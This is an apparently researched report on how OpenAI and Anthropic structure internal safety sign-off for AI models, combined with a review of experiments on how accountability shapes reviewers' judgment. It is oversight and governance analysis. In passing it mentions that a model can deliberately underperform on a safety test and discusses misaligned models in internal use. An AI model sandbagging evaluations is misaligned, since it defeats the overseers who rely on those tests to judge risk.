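# Accountability and deliberation in internal safety sign-off at AI developers

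## What a safety sign-off is and who takes part at AI developers

A safety sign-off is the recorded decision that a developer may train an AI model further, use it internally or release it, given its staff's assessment of the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable models, both published their first rules for such decisions in 2023 and have since rewritten them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three routes to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI development.

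In this report, a reviewer is an employee who assesses the safety evidence and recommends approval, conditions or refusal. The decision-maker is the person or body with authority to accept or reject that recommendation. For example, an engineer who tests whether a model can write working exploits and advises releasing it only behind a filter is a reviewer, and the chief executive who accepts or rejects that advice is the decision-maker. The audience is the identifiable person or body that either of them expects to answer to, such as a particular board committee.

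Accountability is a reviewer's expectation that they may have to justify their judgment to others, with consequences that depend on how others receive the justification. A signature on a form does not make reviewers accountable if they know that nobody will ask them about it. Deliberation is the exchange of reasons among reviewers, and between reviewers and the decision-maker, before the decision is made.

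### Four points at which a model may need approval

Safety sign-off can include decisions made during a model's development as well as just before its release. The first hard decisions about OpenAI's model Astra came during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations run over the previous few days.

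"Critical" is the higher of two capability levels that OpenAI defines. A model at the High level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. A model at the Critical level opens a qualitatively new route, and it needs safeguards during development whether or not anyone plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a high-level goal. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

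OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and stressed that it had not yet classified the model as Critical. Later in August it disclosed a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks) and a hold on its largest planned such run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, making it the company's first model at that level.

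Approval for continued training is the least settled of the four. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The older framework has a weaker version of the same idea. If forecasts and threat models suggest severe risk during development, OpenAI selects a checkpoint (a saved intermediate state of the model) and assesses it.

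The next stage is internal use. A developer's staff can use a new model for code and research well before any customer sees it, often with broader access to the company's systems than a customer would get. OpenAI includes "significant agents deployed only internally" in the framework's scope if they substantially extend what AI systems can do. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 18, 2026 post, is OpenAI's latest account of the stages and describes a practice in which a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move from internal to external deployment. Researchers first keep the model in sandboxed environments, then test its alignment and monitor it closely once colleagues begin to use it.

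External release has the most elaborate procedure, which the next part of this section describes step by step for both companies. After release, OpenAI requires a new review when it changes the conditions of an existing model so much that the earlier reports no longer apply, for instance by letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). An incremental update also needs one if its capabilities jump unexpectedly. A fine-tuned or compressed version of a model that fell below the High level ordinarily needs no further review. When a change falls between these cases, somebody has to judge whether it is big enough to require a new review, and that judgment can matter as much as the review itself.

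### OpenAI: a group that advises and a leader who decides

OpenAI's release procedure starts with automated tests. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper work, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of the model). If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which matches each way the harm could occur with the measures against it and estimates the remaining risk. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence on the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes alternatives.

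All of these recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees Leadership. The committee has visibility into the process and can review decisions and require reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

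The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. On the central question it only advises. OpenAI says leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members and the chair for renewable one-year terms, so members review the plans of the people who decide each year whether to keep them. The company also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still mitigating the risk. That is a reasonable request, but it also shows members that their superiors would notice excessive caution sooner than insufficient caution.

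Accounts differ on who carries out the assessments beneath the group. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A Turkish newspaper article, Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, describes a reorganisation in which the safety department reports to a vice-president of research and safety, while the post of Head of Preparedness continues. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the merger by saying that safety engineers would have a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. He may well be right, but the merger would also put the people who assess models and the people who build them under one manager. The article is thinly sourced and gives no detail on how OpenAI would protect an assessor who disagrees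 with that manager.

As far as OpenAI's announcements show, version 2 of the framework, dated April 15, 2025, is still in force. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on August 19 that the company was preparing another version, but Astra received its Critical designation two weeks later under version 2. The entries for October 7 to November 9, 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include no replacement.

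OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28 and said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves deployments. It adds one overseer, the board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, for European purposes only.

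### Anthropic: two people who decide and two bodies that hear of it

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, is built around a periodic risk report, while OpenAI's framework is organized by individual deployment. Anthropic publishes this written assessment of its models' risks and its safeguards every three to six months. The company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then comment on it, with instructions to look for weak methods and missing evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment too.

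The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting development or deployment plans. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can choose members of Anthropic's board.

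A developer can argue that its model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same risks. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and trust must both explicitly approve the report rather than just receive it. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It sets conditions, including public acknowledgement and a duty to stay more protective than the competitor, but it does not refer the decision to a higher body. Anthropic's arrangement seems better on this point, because people under commercial pressure are easily persuaded by the argument that others are doing it anyway.

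The condition has a weakness, though. Someone must judge whether a marginal argument played a "major" role, and Anthropic gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the duty of making judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy. The officer is thus the natural person to decide whether their own approval is enough.

Because risk reports do not accompany each release, many decisions must fall between reports. For those, the policy makes the officer responsible for approving "relevant" development or deployment decisions based on the risk assessments. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, it also publishes a separate analysis of that model.

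Anthropic revises this text often. Anthropic (2026) lists versions 3.0 to 3.3 as taking effect between late February and late May 2026, and version 3.4 in July. Some revisions changed who holds which powers. Version 3.2, for example, let the trust request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. It is therefore worth checking the version number before relying on the allocation of roles below.

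| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses | Staff who compile the two reports | Subject-matter experts, who also draft the risk report |
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No standing body; colleagues' comments go up with the report |
| Decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Is told | Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
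| Can block or undo | Board, by reversal | Board and trust, where marginal risk plays a major role |
| Left unstated | How the group votes; whether the committee learns of a rejected recommendation before the decision takes effect | What happens if the two deciders disagree; which decisions are "relevant" |

### Advice, veto and notification

People have quite different reasons to speak up depending on whether they can advise on a decision, block it or only have a right to hear about it. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer who objects to a harmless model suffers a personal penalty *d*, such as annoyed colleagues and blame for a delayed launch. If she lets through a model that does harm, she suffers a penalty *b*. If she puts the chance of harm at *p*, objecting is in her own interest when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *d* / (*b* + *d*).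 If *b* is nine times *d*, objecting is in her interest when she puts the chance of harm above 10%.

That can represent the position of someone with a veto, who bears both consequences in full. If she says no, everybody knows that she stopped the launch. An adviser gets less of the blame for a delay, because a leader who accepts her warning shares it. If that halves *d*, her threshold drops to about 5%. Advisory bodies therefore have the advantage that their members will warn about things they would not have blocked if they had a veto.

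It may not last, however. If an adviser objects to every release and is always overruled, people soon stop reading her objections, and if the leader she advises also controls her reappointment, *d* rises again. She then has reason to object only when she can win, or to ask for conditions mild enough that the leader will grant them. An outsider who sees that leadership always follows a group's advice can't tell whether the group is persuasive or is choosing advice that leadership will accept.

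People who only hear of a decision afterwards face a steeper cost still. By then the model may be running, and to object means to undo something in public. If that triples *d*, the line moves to 25%. Their *b* can also shrink, because someone who did not know of a danger can hardly be blamed for it, and this gives them a reason not to ask many questions. (The numbers are invented; only the directions matter. Nor is any of these lines the right one for society, since what a reviewer personally loses in a catastrophe is a minute part of the harm.)

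Few real bodies fit one of these descriptions exactly. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, which amounts to a veto after the fact. Anthropic's board and trust can veto a decision in one kind of case and are notified in the rest. Even notification alone can strengthen advice, because a leader who overrules a written warning takes a bigger risk if someone above her will read it. Anthropic sends the internal comments to its board and trust as a matter of course, whereas OpenAI's committee can require reports but has to know that there is something to ask for.

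### What outside readers found, and how little is public about internal use

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared the published policies of a wide range of developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability as a common element, meaning that developers intend to set up internal and external oversight of whether they carry out their policies. This shows that companies agree accountability belongs in such a document, but a stated intention doesn't show that the oversight exists. METR also cautions that each policy is unique and takes its own approach to managing risk. For example, an advisory group without a veto and a board with one would both count as internal oversight.

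*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more critical of version 2 of OpenAI's framework. It welcomes the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models in internal use, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This matters for sign-off because the Safety Advisory Group has to find that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. If nobody has fixed how sure its members must be, two honest reviewers with the same evidence can follow the rules and reach opposite findings.

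In October 2024, Anthropic reported several instances in which it had not followed the letter of its policy, including a round of evaluations completed three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that all of them posed minimal risk. Under its current policy, Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year. The review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, so a clean result would not show whether its decisions were good.

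The published rules are least detailed for internal use. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model at the High level in cybersecurity. For a model at the High level in AI self-improvement, the risk-specific guideline lists only security controls, although a model that speeds up AI research would presumably do much of its work inside the company. OpenAI writes in its legal framework that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use (where applicable)", but does not name the approver. The November post goes further by requiring a review between stages, but the determinations still only "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

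Anthropic is more specific about disclosure than about prior approval. Its risk reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models did, including at least those it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that such a model is in internal use, but staff may have been using the model for a while before that determination. If the company decided to deploy the model between two risk reports, the next report explains how it made the decision and whether the decision still appears reasonable given anything learned since.

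Employees can see somewhat more than the public. At least 200 Anthropic staff receive the unredacted risk reports, and OpenAI staff may request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. OpenAI has also begun to admit embedded evaluators, members of outside organisations who work inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, 2026. Everyone else must mostly infer a model's approval for internal use from what the company publishes later.

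## How expecting to justify a judgment changes it

OpenAI and Anthropic both make some people justify a safety judgment to others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied the effects of such accountability since the early 1980s, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that only specialised and carefully designed forms make people more self-critical and less prone to bias.

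### Three ways to prepare for an audience

Tetlock assumes that people want the approval of those they answer to and would rather not think harder than they have to. How they handle a judgment they expect to justify depends on whether they know the audience's views and whether they have already committed to a position.

Suppose a reviewer has to say whether a new model needs a filter against requests for malware. She has no opinion yet, but she knows that the vice-president who will read her memo thinks filters annoy customers. The easiest thing she can do is adopt his view, which Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. She isn't necessarily lying, since arguments against the filter may come to mind more readily.

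Now suppose she has no idea what the vice-president thinks. She cannot adopt his view, so she has to imagine the objections he might raise if he favoured the filter and those he might raise if he opposed it. This is the response a designer of safety sign-off would want. It is called pre-emptive self-criticism, and it means looking for weaknesses in one's own view before an audience can point them out.

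Finally, suppose that last month she approved the previous model without a filter and now has to defend that decision. If she changes her mind, she may seem unwilling to stand by her judgment. She is therefore likely to spend most of her effort finding reasons why she was right, which is called defensive bolstering.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) point out in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* that these responses can mix. Someone facing an unknown audience might guess at its views, shift towards them and still think through the objections. A safety reviewer's situation will often be mixed too, because she knows roughly what her superiors want, doesn't know how they will take a particular finding, and has approved similar models before.

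### The experiments on known and unknown audiences

Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 essay by Tetlock, describes two experiments he published in 1983. In one, some people expected to justify their views to someone they knew to be liberal or conservative. They moved their stated positions towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Others expected to answer to someone whose views they did not know. They did not shift their positions, but they thought in more complex ways and seemed to anticipate counterarguments.

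The other experiment, by Tetlock, tested the primacy effect, which is the tendency to give too much weight to the evidence we read first because it affects how we interpret the rest. People judged a murder case, and accountability eliminated the primacy effect and improved their memory of the evidence. But they read the evidence with a more open mind only if they knew they were accountable before they saw it. This is probably because people who learn they are accountable afterwards have already interpreted the evidence and can't read it afresh.

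Timing mattered again in a task with right answers. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed people how real test-takers had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the test-takers' other answers. Accountability made the predictions more accurate and the predictors less overconfident when people were told about it before they saw the evidence rather than after. This is better evidence about sign-off than the experiments on political opinions, where nobody can check whether more complex thinking brought people closer to the truth.

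Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger studied all three responses in one experiment, with 325 subjects and four political issues: affirmative action quotas, tuition at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. The experimenters promised some subjects complete anonymity. They told the others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of these accountable subjects learned nothing about the other participant's views, some learned that those views were consistently liberal, and some learned that they were consistently conservative.

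Half the subjects wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, and half marked their position first. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal. Two coders then scored the written thoughts for "integrative complexity", also from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means the writer considered the issue from a single angle. A score of 3 means the writer recognised at least two perspectives, and higher scores require connecting them.

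| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Stated position, thoughts first | Stated position, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who thought before taking a position, those who faced an unknown audience had the most complex thoughts, and those who knew their audience's political views shifted their own towards them. Among people who took a position first, accountability made thinking simpler whatever the audience. Facing an unknown audience raised complexity by about half a point when people thought first and lowered it by a quarter of a point when they took a position first.

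That reversal matters a lot for how a developer runs its reviews. The people who took a position first also knew in advance that they would have to justify it, but knowing this didn't protect them, because they had committed themselves before working through the issue. If a company tells its reviewers on Monday that they will answer to the board, then asks them for a quick yes or no that afternoon, they might spend the rest of the week bolstering that answer.

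Committing to a position simplified people's thinking only when they also expected to be asked about it. The researchers had predicted that commitment would have this effect even if nobody would ever ask, but the anonymous subjects scored about the same whether or not they had committed first.

The other surprise was that people adopted the audience's view only when they had time to think first, whereas a reflex should have appeared in either order. People who expected a liberal listener listed more liberal thoughts than the anonymous subjects did (2.00 per issue against 1.75) and fewer conservative ones (0.49 against 0.78), and such differences explained a good part of the shift in stated positions. These people seem to have partly reasoned their way to the listener's view. This is worrying for sign-off because a reviewer who conforms this way can write pages of sincere reasoning and may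 not feel pressured.

The benefit is also smaller than the label "complex thinking" suggests. The best group averaged 2.05 on a scale where 3 means seeing two sides of an issue, so its typical member was about halfway between seeing one side and seeing two. People who expected a conservative listener also benefited. On a separate measure of how far people's thoughts pointed in different directions, they did as well as those who knew nothing about their listener. Most of the subjects were liberal, so they could expect a conservative to disagree with them.

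### When accountability should lead to better thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They expect a person to think self-critically and with effort when she learns, before she forms a view, that she is accountable to an audience whose views she does not know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in both accuracy and how she reached her judgment, and, in her eyes, entitled to ask.

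The experiments above explain why reviewers need to be told early that they will have to justify their judgment, and why they need to be uncertain of the audience's views. The other conditions concern what would count as a good answer. An audience that knows little about the subject will accept reasons that merely sound right, and a reviewer who realises this has no need to find better ones. For example, a board member who has never heard that a model can deliberately underperform on a test will not ask whether this one did. A reviewer who expects to answer to that board member could leave the question out without being challenged.

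An interest in accuracy matters because every audience rewards something. If a reviewer thinks that the people above her mainly want to hear that the launch is on schedule, she will use her extra effort to make the schedule look reasonable. An interest in her reasoning gives her cause to examine each step, whereas an audience that only wants a verdict leaves her free to reach it however she likes. (Whether she should also answer for how things turn out is a separate choice, with its own experiments.)

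Legitimacy affects whether a reviewer takes the questions seriously. In his interview with Government Executive, Tetlock spoke of an audience that people respect. A reviewer who thinks her questioners have no business asking, or are looking for somebody to blame, can give whatever answers end the conversation soonest. Tetlock added that people must not feel under pressure to justify what they have previously said or done. This is hard to achieve in a company where the same reviewers assess successive versions of a model, because they may feel pressure to defend their earlier judgments.

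The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Tetlock's experiments directly varied the timing and the audience's views. None of them isolated the effect of an audience being well informed, interested in accuracy or legitimate, though the arguments for these conditions are plausible. The conditions also conflict in practice, because the people inside a developer who know enough to ask good questions about a model are mostly people whose views on releasing it are already known.

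### How irrelevant details gain weight

Even under good conditions, accountability can make judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grades of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 31 or 3. Others also learned details that earlier raters had judged useless for predicting grades. For example, Robert played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, described himself as cheerful, and had never dated anyone for more than two months.

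Useless facts often change people's predictions when they shouldn't, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Subjects predicted students' grades, knowing that the average was about 3.0. When they knew only how many hours a student studied, those whose answers were confidential predicted a grade 0.58 points from the average, higher for a hard-working student and lower for an idle one. Adding useless facts reduced this distance to 0.32. Among subjects who expected an interview about their judgment, it fell from 0.62 to 0.11. The useless facts therefore reduced the distance by a little under half for the unaccountable subjects and by more than four-fifths for the accountable ones.

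The results were similar when subjects estimated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. The distance between accountable subjects' estimates and the midpoint again shrank by about four-fifths, compared with less than two-fifths for the other subjects.

To test whether accountable people were just playing safe by staying near the average, Tetlock and Boettger gave some subjects additional relevant facts that pointed the same way as the study hours, for example that the hard-working Robert found most of his courses extremely interesting. Accountable subjects then made more extreme predictions than unaccountable ones (0.78 points from the average against 0.67), so they were willing to be bold if the facts seemed to support it. But they tried too hard to find meaning in irrelevant facts. One read Robert's short relationships as emotional instability, and another took his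 cheerfulness for superficiality.

The students had some reason to look for meaning in the useless facts, since researchers do not normally hand people irrelevant information, although the experimenters had told them that they might not find it useful and could fall back on the average. Reviewers probably make the same assumption about the files they receive, so the same problem could arise in sign-off. If the people who built a model submit one alarming test result and forty pages of reassuring material that has little bearing on it, a conscientious reviewer will try to take all forty pages into account.

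This finding is awkward because the accountable students were in roughly the situation that Lerner and Tetlock recommend. They learned about the interview before they saw any evidence, they had no commitments, nobody had told them what the interviewers thought, and the interview was to be about how people use information. As expected, their thinking became more complex, but this appears to have been part of the problem. When Tetlock and Boettger statistically controlled for the complexity of the students' thinking, the effect of accountability shrank.

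More careful thought therefore seems to help where people would otherwise ignore good evidence, and to hurt where they would otherwise ignore bad evidence. It should help a reviewer who fixes on the first result she sees, but it may hurt one whose file contains a single decisive test and a lot of material that doesn't bear on the risk. Telling the second reviewer to be thorough would only make things worse, so the developer probably has to have someone remove or mark the irrelevant material before she gets the file.

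### Options that are easy to defend

The judgment that is easiest to defend isn't always the one most likely to be right. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers advised American intelligence agencies on how to hold analysts accountable. In various experiments they cite, accountable people avoided risk, avoided options with unclear odds rather indiscriminately, put more into projects that were already failing, and fell more easily for plausible but wrong reasoning. Hall (2015) adds harms found in workplace research, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

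Job security affects how people defend themselves. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms that the company's leadership can renew or not. Fox and Staw's result suggests that tough questioning by a sceptical board, which many people would recommend for an AI developer, could make them cling to earlier approvals.

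Approval with conditions may be the easiest recommendation to defend in a safety review. It shows leadership that the reviewer is reasonable, and it records her concern in case something goes wrong. It will often be the correct recommendation too, but she may choose the conditions for how they will look. For example, she might require "close monitoring" of a model whose most serious misuse would happen where the company can't monitor it.

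### Would the bias favour refusal or release?

In 1994, Tetlock and Boettger found that accountability strengthened people's attachment to the status quo in decisions about drug approval. Tetlock and Mellers cite the study as a case of accountability making people averse to risk. The two descriptions coincide for a new drug, because an official who keeps the status quo keeps the drug off the market and so avoids the new risk.

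At an AI developer, a bias towards the status quo can favour either stopping or release. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, its own framework would have required it to halt development if it confirmed those capabilities before suitable safeguards were specified. Continuing would then have needed a special justification, so the bias would have favoured stopping. But suppose a reviewer is assessing the fifth update of a model that millions of people already use. Marketing has set a date, customers expect the update, and the previous four were released without trouble. The bias would then favour release, because a reviewer who says no changes the plan and has to explain why.

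It would probably favour release in most decisions, because most releases are routine. This is an inference from a study of drugs, and it may not hold if reviewers care more about which mistake their audience would punish than about which option is the default. After a serious incident, even a routine release can feel dangerous to approve. But as the previous section described, OpenAI asks its advisory group to be as non-disruptive as possible, so members have a reason to expect more trouble from an unnecessary refusal than from a slightly careless approval.

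A developer can try to change the default by requiring written approval before a model moves to the next step. OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run would do something similar for training. It would have less effect if everyone had already planned around the run's completion, since they would still treat approval as the default.

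Even if accountability made reviewers refuse more often, it would not necessarily make them better at spotting danger. Tetlock and Mellers make this point with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case and how much evidence they require before raising an alarm. In an invented example, two reviewers each assess 100 dangerous models and 100 harmless ones. The nervous reviewer stops 90 dangerous models and 30 harmless ones, while the relaxed reviewer stops 56 dangerous models and 5 harmless ones. On the theory's usual assumptions, the two have almost exactly the same ability. Making the relaxed reviewer answer to an audience that fears a catastrophe might make her as cautious as the nervous one. That could well be worth doing, since a missed danger may do far more harm than a delayed launch, but she would be no better at telling dangerous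 models from harmless ones.

### How firm the findings are

A systematic review by Aleksovska (2019) included 266 experiments on accountability from 211 studies published up to 2016. That total overstates what is known about sign-off, because the experiments range from bargaining and consumer choice to the training of ten- to twelve-year-old footballers. The search also covered only published work, and journals have tended to favor experiments that found an effect.

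Some of the central results have support from more than one experiment. The 1989 study reproduced the 1983 contrast between known and unknown audiences, though only among people who thought before taking a position. Tetlock led both studies, so this isn't an independent check. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), a separate team, come closer to providing one. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, they ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They expected people to cling to first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and initial numbers more under time pressure, and less when they had reason to worry about their judgment. Tetlock and Mellers credit them with showing that accountability makes people take evidence against their own hypotheses more seriously.

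The claim that accountability can help or harm depending on the circumstances therefore seems quite safe. Lerner (2003) built a framework around this variation, in which accountability can weaken a bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. The evidence that timing matters also looks fairly solid, since timing made a difference in judgments of a murder case, personality predictions and political opinions. The sizes of the effects are much less certain. The study of Robert's grades had only ten people in each condition, so the figure of four-fifths is a poor basis for planning a review process.

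### From students to safety reviewers

Working professionals do not always react to accountability as students do. For *Do the Right Thing* (1999), Brown staged a simulated meeting about advertising copy with account, research and creative staff from several agencies. The effects of accountability differed considerably from those in the laboratory. It did not always lead participants to stress the most accurate information, and could also push them towards information acceptable to the groups they felt they answered to. An advertising meeting differs greatly from a cyber evaluation, but both involve colleagues with different jobs, a product someone wants to ship, and audiences whose preferences everyone knows.

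Auditors may be a closer match, since they assess evidence about other people's work and sign their names to the result. Aleksovska lists several experiments on them. Two from 1997, by Glover and by Hoffman and Patton, examined how auditors deal with irrelevant information when they are accountable.

Expertise could help or hurt. A specialist in cyber evaluations is better placed than an undergraduate to recognise a worthless test, which should protect her somewhat from dilution. But she can also build a stronger defence of a mistaken view, and she usually starts with an opinion. If she designed the test or has argued publicly that such risks are overblown, she will have formed a view before anyone tells her she must justify her judgment. A developer could give part of the assessment to someone new to the model, who would know less about it but would have no earlier position to defend.

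Time and repeated contact with the audience also matter. Subjects in the 1989 experiment had five minutes to write down their thoughts and expected one conversation with another participant. A reviewer may work for weeks, which gives her more opportunity to find objections to her own view. She will also present to the same executives repeatedly, so even if she doesn't know their views at first, she may be able to predict them after a few months.

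None of these experiments used an AI developer's staff as subjects. Aleksovska's search covered studies only through 2016, seven years before OpenAI and Anthropic published their first rules for these decisions. Tetlock and Mellers recommended that intelligence agencies test changes to accountability in careful, phased field trials to check that the good effects outweigh the bad. The case for doing so at AI developers is at least as strong.

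Most of these experiments compared accountable people with people who were completely anonymous, which hardly any employee is. A reviewer already answers to her manager, her colleagues and whoever decides her next promotion. If a developer adds a board committee, it becomes one more audience for her to weigh against the others, and it may have little influence on her if her manager's opinion counts for more. Comparisons between different audiences and between early and late notice are therefore more useful to a developer than comparisons between having an audience and having none.

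## Choosing who the reviewers answer to

Reviewers at an AI developer already answer to somebody, so the developer has to choose which audiences to add and how much each should count. The experiments suggest asking whether reviewers know a possible audience's views beforehand, whether that audience can see and understand the evidence, what it can do to the reviewers, and whether it checks their work before or after the decision.

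### The chief executive, colleagues and the board

The chief executive can see whatever he asks for, and he sees it before the decision because he is the one deciding. But reviewers know his views better than almost anyone's. He sets launch dates and talks to investors in public, and his opinion can advance or end their careers. So they are likely to shift towards what they think he wants, as Tetlock's subjects did when they knew a listener's politics. A chief executive can lessen this by keeping his opinion of a model to himself until the recommendation arrives, though he can't hide that the company needs revenue. He still has to question his reviewers to decide well, and the danger is that they will care only about his questions.

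Colleagues are usually the best judges of a test. Someone who runs cyber evaluations will notice that a model had too few attempts at an exploit, or lacked the tools a real attacker would use. Colleagues can also look while there is still time to rerun the test, as they do at Anthropic when they comment on the draft risk report. They have little formal power over a reviewer, but she has to keep working with them and probably cares what they think of her. However, they share the company's assumptions and often have a financial interest in its success, since AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares. If everyone at the company believes that the monitoring system works, colleagues probably won't question it.

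A committee of the board sits above the chief executive, and most reviewers meet its members too rarely to predict their views. It can also have power over releases. In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. But directors work part-time, mostly see what management sends them, and may know too little to spot a weak evaluation. They may also hear of a release only after it has happened, when objecting is hardest.

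So the most independent internal audience also knows the least about the models. Outside evaluators might fill that gap, because they understand the tests and the developer doesn't pay their salaries, but how much they can do depends on their contracts.

### What evaluators asked for and what the companies promised

Outsiders have tested unreleased models for several years, but at first this hardly made anyone accountable. METR declined to describe its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as auditing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had too little access for a proper evaluation. Nobody formally expected its results to affect the decision to deploy, so a reviewer at either company could have ignored them without having to explain why.

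In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 to do the same and give them "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express.

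AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18, proposes what such promises should mean. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions. The first is independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. The second is variety. A company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.

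Under the third condition, evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should have prompt and unfiltered communication with the company's board. They should also be able to publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, which may protect only things like critical intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy and security. The fourth is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. The fifth is access equal to that of the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with relevant staff.

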